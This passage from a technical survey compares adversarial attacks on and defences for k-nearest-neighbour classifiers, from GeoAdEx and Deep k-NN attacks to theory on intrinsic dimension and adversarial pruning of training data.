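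A few data sets account for most of the average gain. At k = 3, GeoAdEx's changes are at least 14% smaller on three data sets and less than 4% smaller on the other four. The 95% confidence intervals of GeoAdEx and the gradient attack don't overlap on three data sets at k = 3, on three at k = 5 and on none at k = 7. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two attacks are equally good, and if both ran on the same splits, comparing them split by split would be more sensitive. Still, GeoAdEx wins on four of the seven data sets at k = 7, and its lead there is much less secure than that count suggests.

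These numbers have no lower bounds to compare them with, because the approximate version of GeoAdEx that produced them can't guarantee one and the experiments include no separate verifier. The GeoAdEx results show that the older attacks overshoot the minimum, by 25% or more in some cases, but it is unknown how far GeoAdEx's own changes are from that minimum.

### Three oddities in the results

GeoAdEx should never return a larger change than the gradient attack that starts it, yet at k = 7 its mean change is larger on Australian, Letters and fmnist06. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they could also come from how GeoAdEx was started. On Covtype, the gradient attack took 1,225 seconds on its own, while GeoAdEx took 727 seconds including its starting run. That run must have been shorter than the one in the comparison, and was probably weaker. When GeoAdEx runs out of time,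 which is more likely at k = 7, it returns the weaker result.

The supplement lists exactly the same running times for k = 3, 5 and 7, down to the confidence intervals. That can't be right, because GeoAdEx has many more bisectors to test per cell at k = 7 than at k = 3. Someone probably copied the k = 3 figures into the other rows.

Wang and colleagues gave both an upper and a lower bound for any k, as their abstract states, two years before Sitawarin and colleagues wrote that no earlier approach to adversarial examples for k-NN had done so. Sitawarin and colleagues could fairly have made a narrower claim, because the exact version of GeoAdEx produces both bounds in one search and eventually closes the gap between them. The earlier bounds come from two separate procedures and can leave a gap however long they run.

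### What the extra time buys

These are the printed times, in seconds, for 100 test points. The k = 1 columns give the times for the exact versions of three attacks, which all find the same distances.

| Data set | QP, k = 1 | Region-based, k = 1 | GeoAdEx, k = 1 | QP-greedy, k = 3 | Region-based, k = 3 | Gradient, k = 3 | GeoAdEx, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 2 | 72 | 17 | 361 | 8 | 654 | 3,351 |
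| Covtype | 10 | 7,186 | 38 | 363 | 925 | 1,225 | 727 |
| Diabetes | 2 | 66 | 15 | 128 | 9 | 465 | 1,987 |
| Fourclass | 25 | 59 | 39 | 129 | 7 | 336 | 1,424 |
| Gaussian | 159 | 9,109 | 476 | 226 | 599 | 811 | 2,525 |
| Letters | 78 | 34,997 | 7,450 | 259 | 1,555 | 3,372 | 4,030 |
| fmnist06 | 333 | 18,461 | 19,307 | 272 | 2,151 | 972 | 6,427 |

For one neighbour, the quadratic programs with screening are the fastest on every data set. On Letters they take 78 seconds, while GeoAdEx takes about two hours and the region-based attack almost ten hours. Much of the difference is due to the solver, since the region-based code calls a general commercial package and the other two use greedy coordinate ascent. GeoAdEx still has to solve many more programs than the method with screening.

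The times for k = 3 are harder to interpret. Sitawarin and colleagues call the gradient attack the fastest, but in their figures it is never the fastest, and it is the slowest on Covtype. This mismatch may be because they adjusted the attacks' settings to bring the running times closer together. That adjustment also makes a single time per attack a poor measure of how quickly the attack finds a good change.

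To get round this, they reran the attacks on Australian, Covtype and Diabetes with many different settings and plotted the mean size of the changes against total running time. With about one second per point, at least one older attack was faster than GeoAdEx and found smaller changes on Australian and Diabetes. With more time, GeoAdEx's changes were 10% smaller than the second-best attack's on Australian, 15% smaller on Covtype and 20% smaller on Diabetes.

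In most settings the older attacks gained little or nothing from extra time. GeoAdEx still found smaller changes than they did, so a plateau does not show that an attack has reached the minimum. On the Australian and Diabetes datasets, the region-based attack's curve stops because the attack soon runs out of regions to search.

### When the classes overlap

On the Gaussian data, GeoAdEx has its largest lead over QP-greedy and the region-based attack. At k = 7, QP-greedy's changes are 3.7 times as large as GeoAdEx's, and the region-based attack's are 5.2 times as large. Sitawarin and colleagues suspected that overlap between the two classes causes this, and tested the idea with k = 5.

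One experiment used two classes drawn from 20-dimensional Gaussian distributions with variance 1 in every direction, centred at α and −α on the first axis. The separation was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 2α² here, and α varied from 0.3 to 1.5. The best possible classifier would label about 62% of inputs correctly at the smallest separation and about 93% at the largest. GeoAdEx's advantage was greatest where the classes overlapped most.

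When the classes overlap heavily, many test points have a close vote. If three of the five neighbours belong to the true class and two to the wrong one, replacing one true-class neighbour with a wrong-class point flips the label. An outward search examines nearby replacements first. QP-greedy picks a group of three wrong-class points and may leave out the two that are already neighbours. The region-based attack moves the test point towards a cell around a wrong-class training point, and in 20 dimensions that cell can be much farther away than the nearest facet.

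Results on the real data sets, with separations estimated from samples, follow the same pattern against these two attacks. The advantage over the gradient attack is smaller, at 4% to 13% on the default Gaussian data, so the often-repeated factor of five applies only to the weakest competing attack.

### Why the rankings change from paper to paper

The region-based attack's ranking varies between papers. It came first in Yang and colleagues' tests, but they measured changes in ℓ∞, which favours linear programs, and compared it with much weaker attacks. Sitawarin and Wagner found that it nearly matched the gradient attack at k = 3 on MNIST 3s and 5s with all 784 pixels. It came last every time in the seven-data-set comparison.

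The last two tests differed in the number of features, the separation between the classes and the time allowed. The region-based attack had 11 hours for 100 images of 3s and 5s in the earlier test, but between 7 seconds and 36 minutes per data set in the later one. Its code also ran in parallel and used compiled extensions, whereas the other attacks used plain Python, so a difference in running time may reflect the programming as much as the method.

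GeoAdEx's lead over the gradient attack shrinks as k grows, because each cell takes longer to process while the time limit stays at 100 seconds per point. Nobody has shown that this lead would disappear with a longer limit. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that no attack is best on every data set.

Their comparison covers at most 54 features and k = 7, so it doesn't show how well GeoAdEx would do on images with hundreds of pixels, where even finding which bisectors contain a facet takes more computation.

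### A test against the exact verifier

The verifier of Ranzato and colleagues could supply the missing true distances for k > 1. Their 2025 evaluation compares it with earlier certification methods, but no published test appears to compare it with these attacks on the same points.

Such a test would be simple to design for ℓ∞ changes. If an attack finds a change of ℓ∞ size t, the verifier can check whether the radius 0.95t is safe. If it is, the attack's change is at most about 5% larger than necessary. If it isn't, the check proves that a smaller change exists, because the verifier is complete. One check per point shows how often an attack comes within 5%, and bisection gives the exact error.

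The attacks would have to minimise the ℓ∞ size as well. Otherwise the difference between two measures would look like a fault in the attacks. QP-greedy can do this if linear programs replace its quadratic ones, and Yang and colleagues' attack already does.

### Choosing an attack and a verifier

For one neighbour the choice is easy, since the exact method handles 60,000 training images of 784 pixels in a few seconds each. For more neighbours, the best choice depends on the number of features, the time available and the measure of size:

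| Situation | Attack | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, ℓ2 changes | Quadratic programs with screening | The same programs, solved to the end |
| k = 1, ℓ1 or ℓ∞ changes | Linear programs | The same programs |
| k = 3 to 7, up to about 50 features, a minute or more per point | Gradient attack, then GeoAdEx | Bisector bound |
| k = 3 to 7, hundreds of features or only seconds per point | Gradient attack from several starting points, plus QP-greedy | Bisector bound |
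| k in the dozens | Gradient and class-mean attacks | Bisector bound, whose cost doesn't grow with k |
| k above 1, ℓ∞ changes | QP-greedy with linear programs | Exact verifier, or zonotopes if it is too slow |

The advice is least certain for data with hundreds of features, and for changes measured in ℓ∞ when the classifier uses several neighbours, because no published comparison covers all the candidate methods in either case.

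Running more than one attack is simple and often helps. For each test point, the smallest change that any attack finds is still a valid upper bound on the true distance. The mean of these smallest changes can be lower than the mean for any single attack, because different attacks may find the smallest change on different points. Similarly, the best lower bound for each point is the largest one that any sound verifier gives.

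If a large gap remains between the upper and lower bounds for k > 1, it makes sense to work first on whichever bound takes less time to improve. Giving GeoAdEx a longer time limit can lower the upper bound, and using a second multiplier in each dual problem can raise the lower bound. If neither bound changes much, the true distance for that point remains uncertain, and a report should give both bounds.

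## When neighbours are searched among a neural network's features

A k-NN classifier that compares pixels makes too many mistakes on photographs to be useful, however robust it is. Several groups have therefore used a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, and searched for neighbours among those, hoping to combine the network's accuracy with the robustness of the neighbours' vote. The exact attacks don't work on these hybrids, and the first gradient attacks were too weak to show how little an image had to change to be misclassified.

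### Three designs

A neural network processes an input in layers, and the output of any layer can serve as features. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, use several layers at once. Their classifier, Deep k-NN, stores every layer's output for every training point and labels an input as follows:

1. Run the input through the network and record the output of each layer.
2. At each layer, find the k training points with the most similar outputs.
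3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label.
4. Compute the share of held-out examples whose own count, for their true label, is at least as high.
5. Return the label with the largest share.

Papernot and McDaniel call this largest share the credibility of the prediction. With four layers and k = 75, there are 300 neighbours. If 290 of them have the label 6, the other 10 have different labels, so the count for 6 is 10. If 30% of the held-out examples have a count of 10 or more, the credibility is 0.3. A low value indicates that the training data do not support the prediction.

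They expected this design to be robust because an adversarial image starts out close to its true class. If the network mislabels it, some layer must have moved it towards the wrong class, and its neighbours at earlier layers should still have the right label. An attacker would therefore have to make the image resemble training images of the wrong class at every layer, including the first. That layer responds to simple visual details, and it is hard to create the resemblance there without visibly changing the image.

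In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), Sitawarin and Wagner search for neighbours among the features of a single layer. A network that resists small changes to its input can't change its output abruptly, so it has trouble separating similar images from different classes. A k-NN vote can still separate them if the features of images in the same class lie close together. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore expected a robust network combined with k-NN to lose less accuracy than a robust network alone.

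Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, assume that adversarial changes produce images that no physical process could have created. Their classifier finds the 50 nearest images in a database of up to 50 billion and averages the class probabilities the network gives those images. The altered image affects the result only through the choice of neighbours.

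### Why quadratic programs no longer work

Let f(x) be the features of an input x. When the classifier compares features, the bisector constraints are linear in f(x), but the attacker changes x, and f is not linear. Suppose a network has a single input x and computes the feature |x|, which takes two ReLU neurons. If class A has a training point at 0 and class B has one at 4, a 1-NN classifier on this feature returns B when |x| ≥ 2. The B region therefore has two pieces, x ≤ −2 and x ≥ 2. No set of linear constraints describes both pieces, so neither the quadratic programs nor the region-based attack can use the B region.

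An attacker can't rely on finding the smallest change to the features that changes the classification and then looking for an input with those features, because such an input may not exist. For example, if a network turns a number x into the two features max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), one of them is always zero, so no input has the features (1, 1). Even when a matching input exists, the smallest change to the features may not come from the smallest change to the pixels.

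In principle, an attacker could solve an optimization problem for every combination of neighbours in every linear region of a ReLU network, but the number of regions grows very quickly with the size of the network. Jordan and colleagues searched such regions only in very small networks, and their search did not involve choosing neighbours.

The half-gap rule still gives a valid lower bound among the features if the network never increases the distance between two inputs, because an input change of size r then moves the features by at most r. Sitawarin and Wagner trained such a network on MNIST. With k = 1 and first-layer features, the rule guaranteed an average radius of 0.86 and certified 80% of the test images against changes smaller than 0.5. On raw pixels it guaranteed slightly more, 0.96, because the network shrinks the gaps between classes. A gradient attack on the first-layer version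 needed changes of 1.82 on average, about twice the guaranteed radius.

### The loss for several layers

A gradient attack needs only the gradient of the features with respect to the pixels, which backpropagation supplies. For Deep k-NN, the 2020 attack of Sitawarin and Wagner adds up its loss for plain k-NN over a set L of layers:

minimise Σ_{l∈L} Σᵢ max{wᵢ(‖f_l(xᵢ) − f_l(z + δ)‖² − η_l²) + Δ, 0} + c‖δ‖².

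Here f_l is the output of layer l. Each layer needs its own threshold η_l because distances can differ in scale between layers. To save time, the attacker chooses the guide samples by their distance at the first layer and uses the same ones at every layer. In the single-layer design, L contains one layer, so there is one threshold.

The tested version of Dubey and colleagues' defence joins averaged features from three layers and projects them linearly onto 64 dimensions. The attacker measures all distances after the projection. This defence averages predictions instead of counting labels, so the attacker's loss matches it less closely.

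The earlier attack, from Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 study of Deep k-NN, also sums its loss over layers. It uses 75 guides, chosen by their distance at the first layer.

### How Deep k-NN came to look robust

Papernot and McDaniel first tested Deep k-NN on images made to fool the underlying network. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools a network, cut the network's accuracy on MNIST to 0.7%, while Deep k-NN labelled 94.4% of the same images correctly. This is weak evidence that Deep k-NN would withstand an attack aimed at Deep k-NN itself. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the network's decision boundary, so a classifier with a slightly different boundary may well label the image correctly. On images from another standard attack, which doesn't look for the smallest change, Deep k-NN was only 16.8% accurate.

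Papernot and McDaniel also designed an attack on Deep k-NN. It changes an image until its first-layer output resembles that of one guide image from another class, in the hope that the outputs of later layers will also become similar. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, the attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images. Many of the successful images looked ambiguous to a person, which Papernot and McDaniel took as further evidence of robustness.

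With the same limit of 0.3, the 2019 gradient attack reduced Deep k-NN's accuracy to zero. Sitawarin and Wagner also compared the attacks under other conditions:

| Attack on Deep k-NN | Limit on the change | Accuracy left | Mean ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% | – |
| Class mean | None | 13.1% | 4.41 |
| First-layer guide | ℓ2 penalty | 16.0% | 3.46 |
| Gradient | ℓ2 penalty | 0% | 2.16 |
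| First-layer guide | ℓ∞, 0.2 | 88.9% | 2.66 |
| Gradient | ℓ∞, 0.2 | 17.4% | 3.48 |

In the adversarial images whose neighbours they examined, most first-layer neighbours still had the right label, while almost all the final-layer neighbours had the wrong one. So the attacker doesn't have to match the wrong class at every layer. Even if the true class gets all 75 votes at the first layer, the 225 votes from the other three layers can outweigh them. Papernot and McDaniel's attack concentrated on the first layer, although an attack can succeed without winning any votes there.

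Rejecting every prediction with a credibility below 0.1 catches many of these adversarial images, but it also lowers accuracy on unchanged images to 91.15%. Of the adversarial images, 28% still pass with a limit of 0.2 and 43% with a limit of 0.3, even though the attack was not designed to raise credibility.

Sitawarin and Wagner tried this in 2020. When they required all the neighbours to come from the wrong class, the mean ℓ2 size of the changes rose to 4.03, and people could clearly see them. When they required only about 98% of the neighbours to come from the wrong class, the mean was 3.39. They concluded that credibility may be a good filter on MNIST, but that a better attack could still overturn this conclusion.

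### The comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training, a standard defence for neural networks, trains a network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. In Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 tests, adding a k-NN vote on the network's features seemed to strengthen this defence. The mean change needed to fool the classifier rose from 2.91 to 3.04 on MNIST and from 1.24 to 2.30 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

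The k-NN figures came from a simplified attack that dropped the threshold and minimised the sum of squared distances to a fixed group of wrong-class guides, usually 100 on MNIST. With 100 guides, that sum equals 100 times the squared distance to their average, plus a constant. The attack therefore pulls the features towards an average, much as the mean attack does with pixels, although the attacker only needs to win a vote. Sitawarin and Wagner acknowledged that it probably did not find the smallest changes.

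One of the networks tested had been adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes and at first appeared very robust. But a much slower attack that uses only the predicted labels found adversarial changes with a mean size of about 2.0, far smaller than those the gradient attack had found.

The 2020 attack gave a different ranking. Sitawarin and Wagner tested each defence on 100 correctly classified MNIST images, with a normally trained network and with an adversarially trained one. The table gives mean ℓ2 sizes, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%:

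| Defence | Network's training | Accuracy | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | Normal | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Deep k-NN | Adversarial | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Single layer, k = 5 | Normal | 99.1% | 2.10 (94%) | 1.52 |
| Single layer, k = 5 | Adversarial | 98.7% | 2.93 (97%) | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues | Normal | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Dubey and colleagues | Adversarial | 96.8% | 2.70 | 2.40 |

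Without any k-NN, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a mean change of 1.40 for the normal network and 2.83 for the adversarially trained one. Under the 2019 attack, the single-layer defence on adversarially trained features (2.93) and plain 5-NN on pixels (3.32) both appear to beat adversarial training alone. Under the 2020 attack, every k-NN model falls below 2.83, and Dubey and colleagues' defence with a normal network falls below the 1.40 of that network alone.

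All these figures, including the 2.83, are upper bounds. They remove the evidence that k-NN improves on adversarial training, but they don't prove that the adversarially trained network has the larger true distance. The single-layer defence on adversarially trained features does label more unchanged images correctly, 98.7% compared with 96.5% for the network alone.

The 2020 tests used only MNIST, so they don't show how well the web-scale search works on photographs. Dubey and colleagues had partly answered this with tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They allowed the attacker to change each image by 6% of its ℓ2 size. When the attacker knew the network but not the defence, a database of one billion relevant images raised accuracy on attacked images from 3.8% to 46.2%, but lowered it on unchanged images from 76.1% to 68.1%. They report that the defence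 breaks when the attacker can search the same database. It worked better when the attacker's database was much smaller or had few images in common with the defender's, so much of the protection depends on keeping the database secret.

### The ASK attack and defence

The ASK loss, which compares mean distances to each class, also works on the features of any layer. Wang and colleagues used it against Deep k-NN (k = 5) with an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. Accuracy fell to between 35% and 41%, depending on the layers searched. The 2019 gradient attack left accuracy between 51% and 61%, and the trained surrogate of Li and colleagues left it between 51% and 59%. The comparison does not include the stronger 2020 attack, so it doesn't show whether that attack or the ASK attack is better.

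The attacker doesn't need to know which layer the classifier searches. When the classifier searched one of two layers and the attacker targeted the other, accuracy was 49% and 55% in the two cases. Targeting both layers at once lowered it to 39% and 37%, close to the 35% and 37% for an attacker who knew the right layer. Before the attack, all 50 nearest neighbours had the true label for 87% of the images that stayed correctly classified, compared with 23% of those that became misclassified.

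The same loss can also train a defence. ASK-Def adds it to ordinary adversarial training, using examples that maximise the ASK loss, so that the network learns to keep changed images near their own class. The table shows the accuracy of Deep k-NN on one layer under three attacks:

| Attack | Adversarial training | ASK-Def |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, 2019 | 50.8% | 68.1% |
| Trained surrogate | 50.5% | 53.4% |
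| ASK | 36.7% | 43.6% |

Someone who tested only with the 2019 attack would credit the defence with 68% accuracy and a gain of 17 percentage points. Under the ASK attack, accuracy was 44% and the gain was 7 points. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the gain under the ASK attack was only 1 to 4 points.

### Embeddings from large pretrained models

Many developers now take features, or embeddings, from a large pretrained model instead of training their own network. An attacker who has the model's weights and the stored embeddings can in principle use the single-layer loss unchanged, with the pretrained model as f. There seems to be little work from 2025 or 2026 on attacking a k-NN vote over such embeddings, and the closest studies cover attacks on other uses of them.

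In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) change an image to turn its embedding as far as possible from its original direction. The attack takes 50 gradient steps, changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, and needs no labels or knowledge of the task. Across 18 pretrained models, they found that such images disrupt several tasks, including classification and image retrieval, which, like k-NN, ranks stored images by similarity. The attack would probably be inefficient against a k-NN classifier, because it pushes the embedding away from its starting point without aiming at any wrong-class neighbours.

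*Beyond Decision Boundaries* (2026) attacks the similarity between pairs of images in a frozen model by training a generator to produce the altered pairs. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacks detectors of AI-generated images that put a linear layer on pretrained features. When those features came from DINOv2, no attack succeeded more than 62% of the time, even with full access to the detector. The paper attributes this to the stability of DINOv2's features, but the history of Deep k-NN suggests that the attacks may instead have been too weak.

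*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) tests a network that labels images by their distance to class centres. The network kept high accuracy under a standard attack that made the usual linear final layer fail. Wang then built a defence that recomputes some of the centres for each batch of images. This step involves a hard choice of label, which hides the useful gradient, so a standard attack would make the defence look safer than it is. Wang therefore attacked several smooth substitutes and kept the worst result.

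## What makes the distance small, and how pruning the training data raises it

How far an attacker has to move an input depends largely on the training data. If training points from different classes lie close together, small changes are enough, and adding more data of the same kind makes the necessary changes even smaller. More data helps when there is a gap between the classes. A defender can create this gap by deleting training points, which protects k-NN much better than adversarial training does.

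### Mixed labels

Suppose nine in ten inputs near the test point z belong to class A and one in ten to class B, either because of labelling errors or because the features don't determine the class. The overlapping Gaussian classes on which GeoAdEx had its largest lead are an example of the second case. With k = 1, the classifier outputs B throughout the cell around each B training point. As the training set grows, B points appear closer to z, so z's adversarial distance shrinks towards zero.

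Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, prove that the same happens for any fixed k. They assume that the inputs have a probability density, and that the probability of class A varies continuously around z and is neither 0 nor 1 there. The proof goes like this:

1. Pick any radius around z, however small, and place m separate balls within it.
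2. With enough training data, every ball contains at least k training points, so the k nearest neighbours of its centre all lie inside it.
3. The balls don't overlap, so the votes at their centres are independent. Each class has some chance of winning each vote.
4. If m is large enough, A almost certainly wins at one centre and B at another. Whatever label z has, some input within the chosen radius has the other one.

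When one label in ten is B, B has a 95% chance of winning at least one vote with 29 balls for k = 1, 106 for k = 3, 349 for k = 5 and about 89,000 for k = 15. A larger k greatly delays the collapse, but no fixed k can prevent it.

Accuracy can be fairly high even when the distance is small. In the same example, 1-NN's accuracy on new inputs approaches 82% as the training set grows, compared with 90% for the best possible classifier.

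### How many neighbours would be enough

The Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate one possible, gives every input its more probable label. In the example, it answers A everywhere near z, so it is robust there. To be equally robust, k-NN has to get the vote right at every input the attacker can reach, including the one whose neighbours happen to have the fewest A labels.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri show that this works if k is at least of order √(dn log n), for n training points with d features. The robustness of k-NN then approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier as n grows. Using natural logarithms and leaving out the constants, the formula gives:

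| Training set | n | d | √(dn log n) | Share of the training points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (synthetic) | 2,000 | 2 | 174 | 9% |
| MNIST 1 or 7, reduced to 25 features | 13,007 | 25 | 1,755 | 13% |
| MNIST 1 or 7, all pixels | 13,007 | 784 | 9,829 | 76% |
| A million points with ten features | 1,000,000 | 10 | 11,754 | 1.2% |

The theorem also divides by t, the margin by which the probability of the majority label exceeds one half, so the required k is even higher. If three quarters of all training points vote, many of them will be far from the input being classified. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri consider this k too high to use.

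They left open whether k has to be so large. For a fixed margin it doesn't, as a counting argument shows. Balls can pick out at most about n^(d+1) different groups from n training points. If every neighbour has the majority label with probability at least ½ + t, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, puts the chance that a given group of k votes the wrong way at no more than e^(−2kt²). With probability at least 1 − p, then, no such group votes the wrong way as long as

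k ≥ ((d + 1) log n + log(1/p)) / (2t²).

For a million points with ten features, t = 0.25 and p = 0.01, that is about 1,250 neighbours. With its unknown constant set to 1, the original formula gives about 47,000 for the same margin. Both are far more than the nine or fewer neighbours used in most attack experiments.

### Does high dimension make flips cheaper?

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, attribute the small distance to the dimension of the data rather than its labels. They use the local intrinsic dimension, which measures how fast the number of training points grows with distance from z. If doubling a small radius around z multiplies the expected number of points by 2^m, the local intrinsic dimension is m. This dimension can be much smaller than the number of features.

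In m dimensions, the k-th nearest neighbour is roughly k^(1/m) times as far away as the nearest. The hundredth neighbour is about ten times as far away when m = 2, but only about 10% farther when m = 50. When the distances are this close, a small change to the input can reorder the neighbours.

The theorem concerns a straight move from z towards its k-th neighbour. In the limit of large n, the move makes that neighbour the nearest one in expectation if it covers less than half of the way but more than a share

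1 − (2k)^(−2/m).

For k = 100, this share is 41% at m = 20, 19% at m = 50 and 10% at m = 100. Amsaleg and colleagues tested the trend on synthetic data and three real collections, one of them a billion image descriptors, and found that the necessary share fell as the dimension rose. On the billion descriptors, only 22 of 10,000 test points needed a larger share than the formula gives.

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, extended the analysis to search engines that return the most similar items. Furon, a co-author, corrected part of this work in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) by deriving the full probability distribution of the necessary share. Under this distribution, a move that the earlier theorem implies will always succeed often fails. For instance,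 a move of the stated size brings a stored point from rank 100 to rank 1 only about 37% of the time. The trend with dimension still holds after the correction.

The theorem concerns the ranking of neighbours, not their labels, so the neighbour that becomes the nearest may well belong to the same class as z. It also holds the rank k fixed while n grows. When there is a gap between the classes, the rank of the nearest wrong-class point rises with n, because more true-class points fit between it and z. If that point is the hundredth neighbour in a training set of 1,000, it will be roughly the ten-thousandth in a set of 100,000. At m = 50, the share then rises from 19% to 33%, and it keeps rising as the set grows. Whether labels are vulnerable therefore depends on whether the classes mix, although Amsaleg and colleagues call the vulnerability inevitable as data grow in size and dimension, "regardless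 of the nature of the data". Their claim may hold for the ranking of neighbours.

### Dense samples of separate classes

Marc Khoury and Dylan Hadfield-Menell start from the opposite assumption in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. Each class occupies its own surface, usually of much lower dimension than the input space, and the surfaces don't touch. Let R be the smallest distance from any surface to an input that is equally far from two classes. Suppose that every point on a surface has a training point of its own class within a distance s. Then 1-NN correctly labels every input within r of the surfaces if

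s ≤ 2(R − r).

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. An input within r of its own surface is at most r + s from a training point of its own class. It is at least 2R − r from every other surface, and therefore from every training point of another class. The condition ensures that r + s is no larger than 2R − r.

For two parallel surfaces that are 2 apart, R is 1. To withstand changes of up to r = 0.5, the training data need s = 1, whatever the number of features. The number of training points this takes depends on the dimension of the surface. On a flat surface measuring 10 along each side, a square grid needs 50 points to achieve s = 1 in two dimensions and about a trillion in ten. High dimension is still a problem here, but only because nobody can collect enough data.

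Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compare 1-NN with an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees the right label only within R of each training point. This training needs a denser sample than 1-NN, with s ≤ R − r. For the parallel surfaces with r = 0.5, it needs about 1.63^k times as many points when the surfaces have k dimensions, or about 135 times as many for ten dimensions. 1-NN needs fewer points because its Voronoi cells extend far from a densely sampled surface.

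This is consistent with the theorem about mixed labels. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also prove that k-NN with a fixed k is robust well inside regions where the label is certain. The two papers make different assumptions about the data, and most real data sets probably have some regions where labels are mixed and some where the label is certain.

### Removing the fewest points

Yang and colleagues propose a defence called adversarial pruning. The defender picks a radius r and removes as few training points as possible so that any two remaining points with different labels are at least 2r apart. The classifier then uses only the remaining points.

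For 1-NN, changing a remaining training point p by less than r can't change the predicted label. The changed input is less than r from p. Every remaining point with a different label is at least 2r from p, so it is more than r from the input and can't be the nearest.

By the same reasoning, a new input at a distance u from p has a guaranteed radius of r − u. An input farther than r from all remaining points has no guarantee, and pruning can reduce its adversarial distance. In the four-point example with r = 1.1, only a1 and b1 are too close together, at a distance of 2, so removing either one is enough. Removing b1 raises the adversarial distance of z from 1.118 to 1.374, but removing a1 lowers it to 0.5.

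To find the fewest points to remove, the defender draws an edge between every two points that have different labels and are too close together, then looks for the smallest set of points that touches every edge. This is the vertex cover problem again. It is easy with two classes because every edge joins an A point to a B point. A matching is a set of edges that share no points. The defender must remove at least one endpoint of each edge in a matching, so no solution can remove fewer points than the largest matching has edges. With two classes, some set of that many points is always enough, and the defender can use the largest matching to find it. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds this matching in time proportional to the number of edges times √n.

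With three or more classes the problem is NP-hard, and the largest matching can have fewer edges than the number of points that must be removed. For example, if three points from three different classes are all close to one another, the largest matching has one edge, but two points must be removed. A simple alternative is to pick any remaining edge, remove both its endpoints, and repeat until no edges are left. This removes at most twice as many points as necessary, and the remaining points are just as well separated.

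Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had already proposed a more selective kind of pruning for 1-NN. It first marks the training points whose labels are nearly certain, and never removes them. In their half-moon test, more than 95% of a point's 157 nearest training points, and all training points within r of it, had to agree on the label. Their algorithm separates opposite labels by r instead of 2r, yet their theorem states a radius of almost r. That is about twice too large, because the bisector of two points just over r apart is only about r/2 from each.

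### The classifier that pruning approximates

The two methods also have different goals. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri designed theirs to be robust where the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust, which may be nowhere. Suppose the more probable label alternates between A and B in strips much narrower than r. The Bayes-optimal classifier's answer alternates with the strips, so a change of size r can flip its answer on every input. A classifier that always answers A is right only half the time, but no change to the input can flip its answer.

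Yang and colleagues therefore define the r-optimal classifier as the one that maximises astuteness. Astuteness is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly and whose label no change smaller than r can flip. They construct the classifier by choosing one region for each class, with the regions at least 2r apart, to maximise the probability that an input falls in the region for its own class. Every input within r of a region gets that region's label. With r = 0, this is the Bayes-optimal classifier. Pruning solves the same problem using training points instead of probabilities.

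### Gains on nine data sets

Yang and colleagues tested pruning with r = 0.3 on the nine data sets from their attack experiments. They again used ℓ∞, so two remaining points with different labels differed in some feature by at least 0.6 of its full range. The exact region-based attack measured the result for 1-NN. The last three columns give the mean adversarial distance under each defence divided by the mean without any defence:

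| Data set | Points kept by pruning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after pruning | Pruning | Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 93% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.64 |
| Cancer | 98% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Covtype | 71% | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.38 | 4.38 | 0.61 |
| Diabetes | 67% | 69.5% | 66.0% | 4.69 | 4.69 | 0.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or shirt | 61% | 80.0% | 76.5% | 2.59 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
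| Fashion-MNIST, dress or sandal | 87% | 100% | 98.0% | 1.19 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| Fourclass | 68% | 100% | 75.0% | 3.09 | 3.09 | 0.93 |
| Halfmoon | 57% | 92.0% | 84.0% | 2.78 | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 86% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 1.39 | 1.06 | 0.88 |

Pruning increased the mean distance on every data set. Accuracy fell by a quarter on Fourclass and by eight points on Halfmoon. With 200 test points, a change of only a point or two means little.

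The largest gain, a factor of 4.69 on the diabetes data, is also the least impressive, because it probably comes from a classifier that hardly ever predicts the rarer class. Pruning with r = 0.5 left 370 points, and a 3-NN classifier trained on them gave every test point the same label, with 66.0% accuracy. Pruning with r = 0.3 left 379 points and the same accuracy. A constant classifier is useless, even though no perturbation can change its output. The mean distance doesn't penalise it because the mean is taken over only the correctly classified test points.

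The choice of r therefore matters. On Halfmoon, pruning with r = 0.1 kept 85% of the points. Accuracy was 91.5%, and the distance still grew by a factor of 2.60. Raising r to 0.3 lowered accuracy by another 7.5 points, and the factor was 2.78. At r = 0.5, accuracy fell to 48%.

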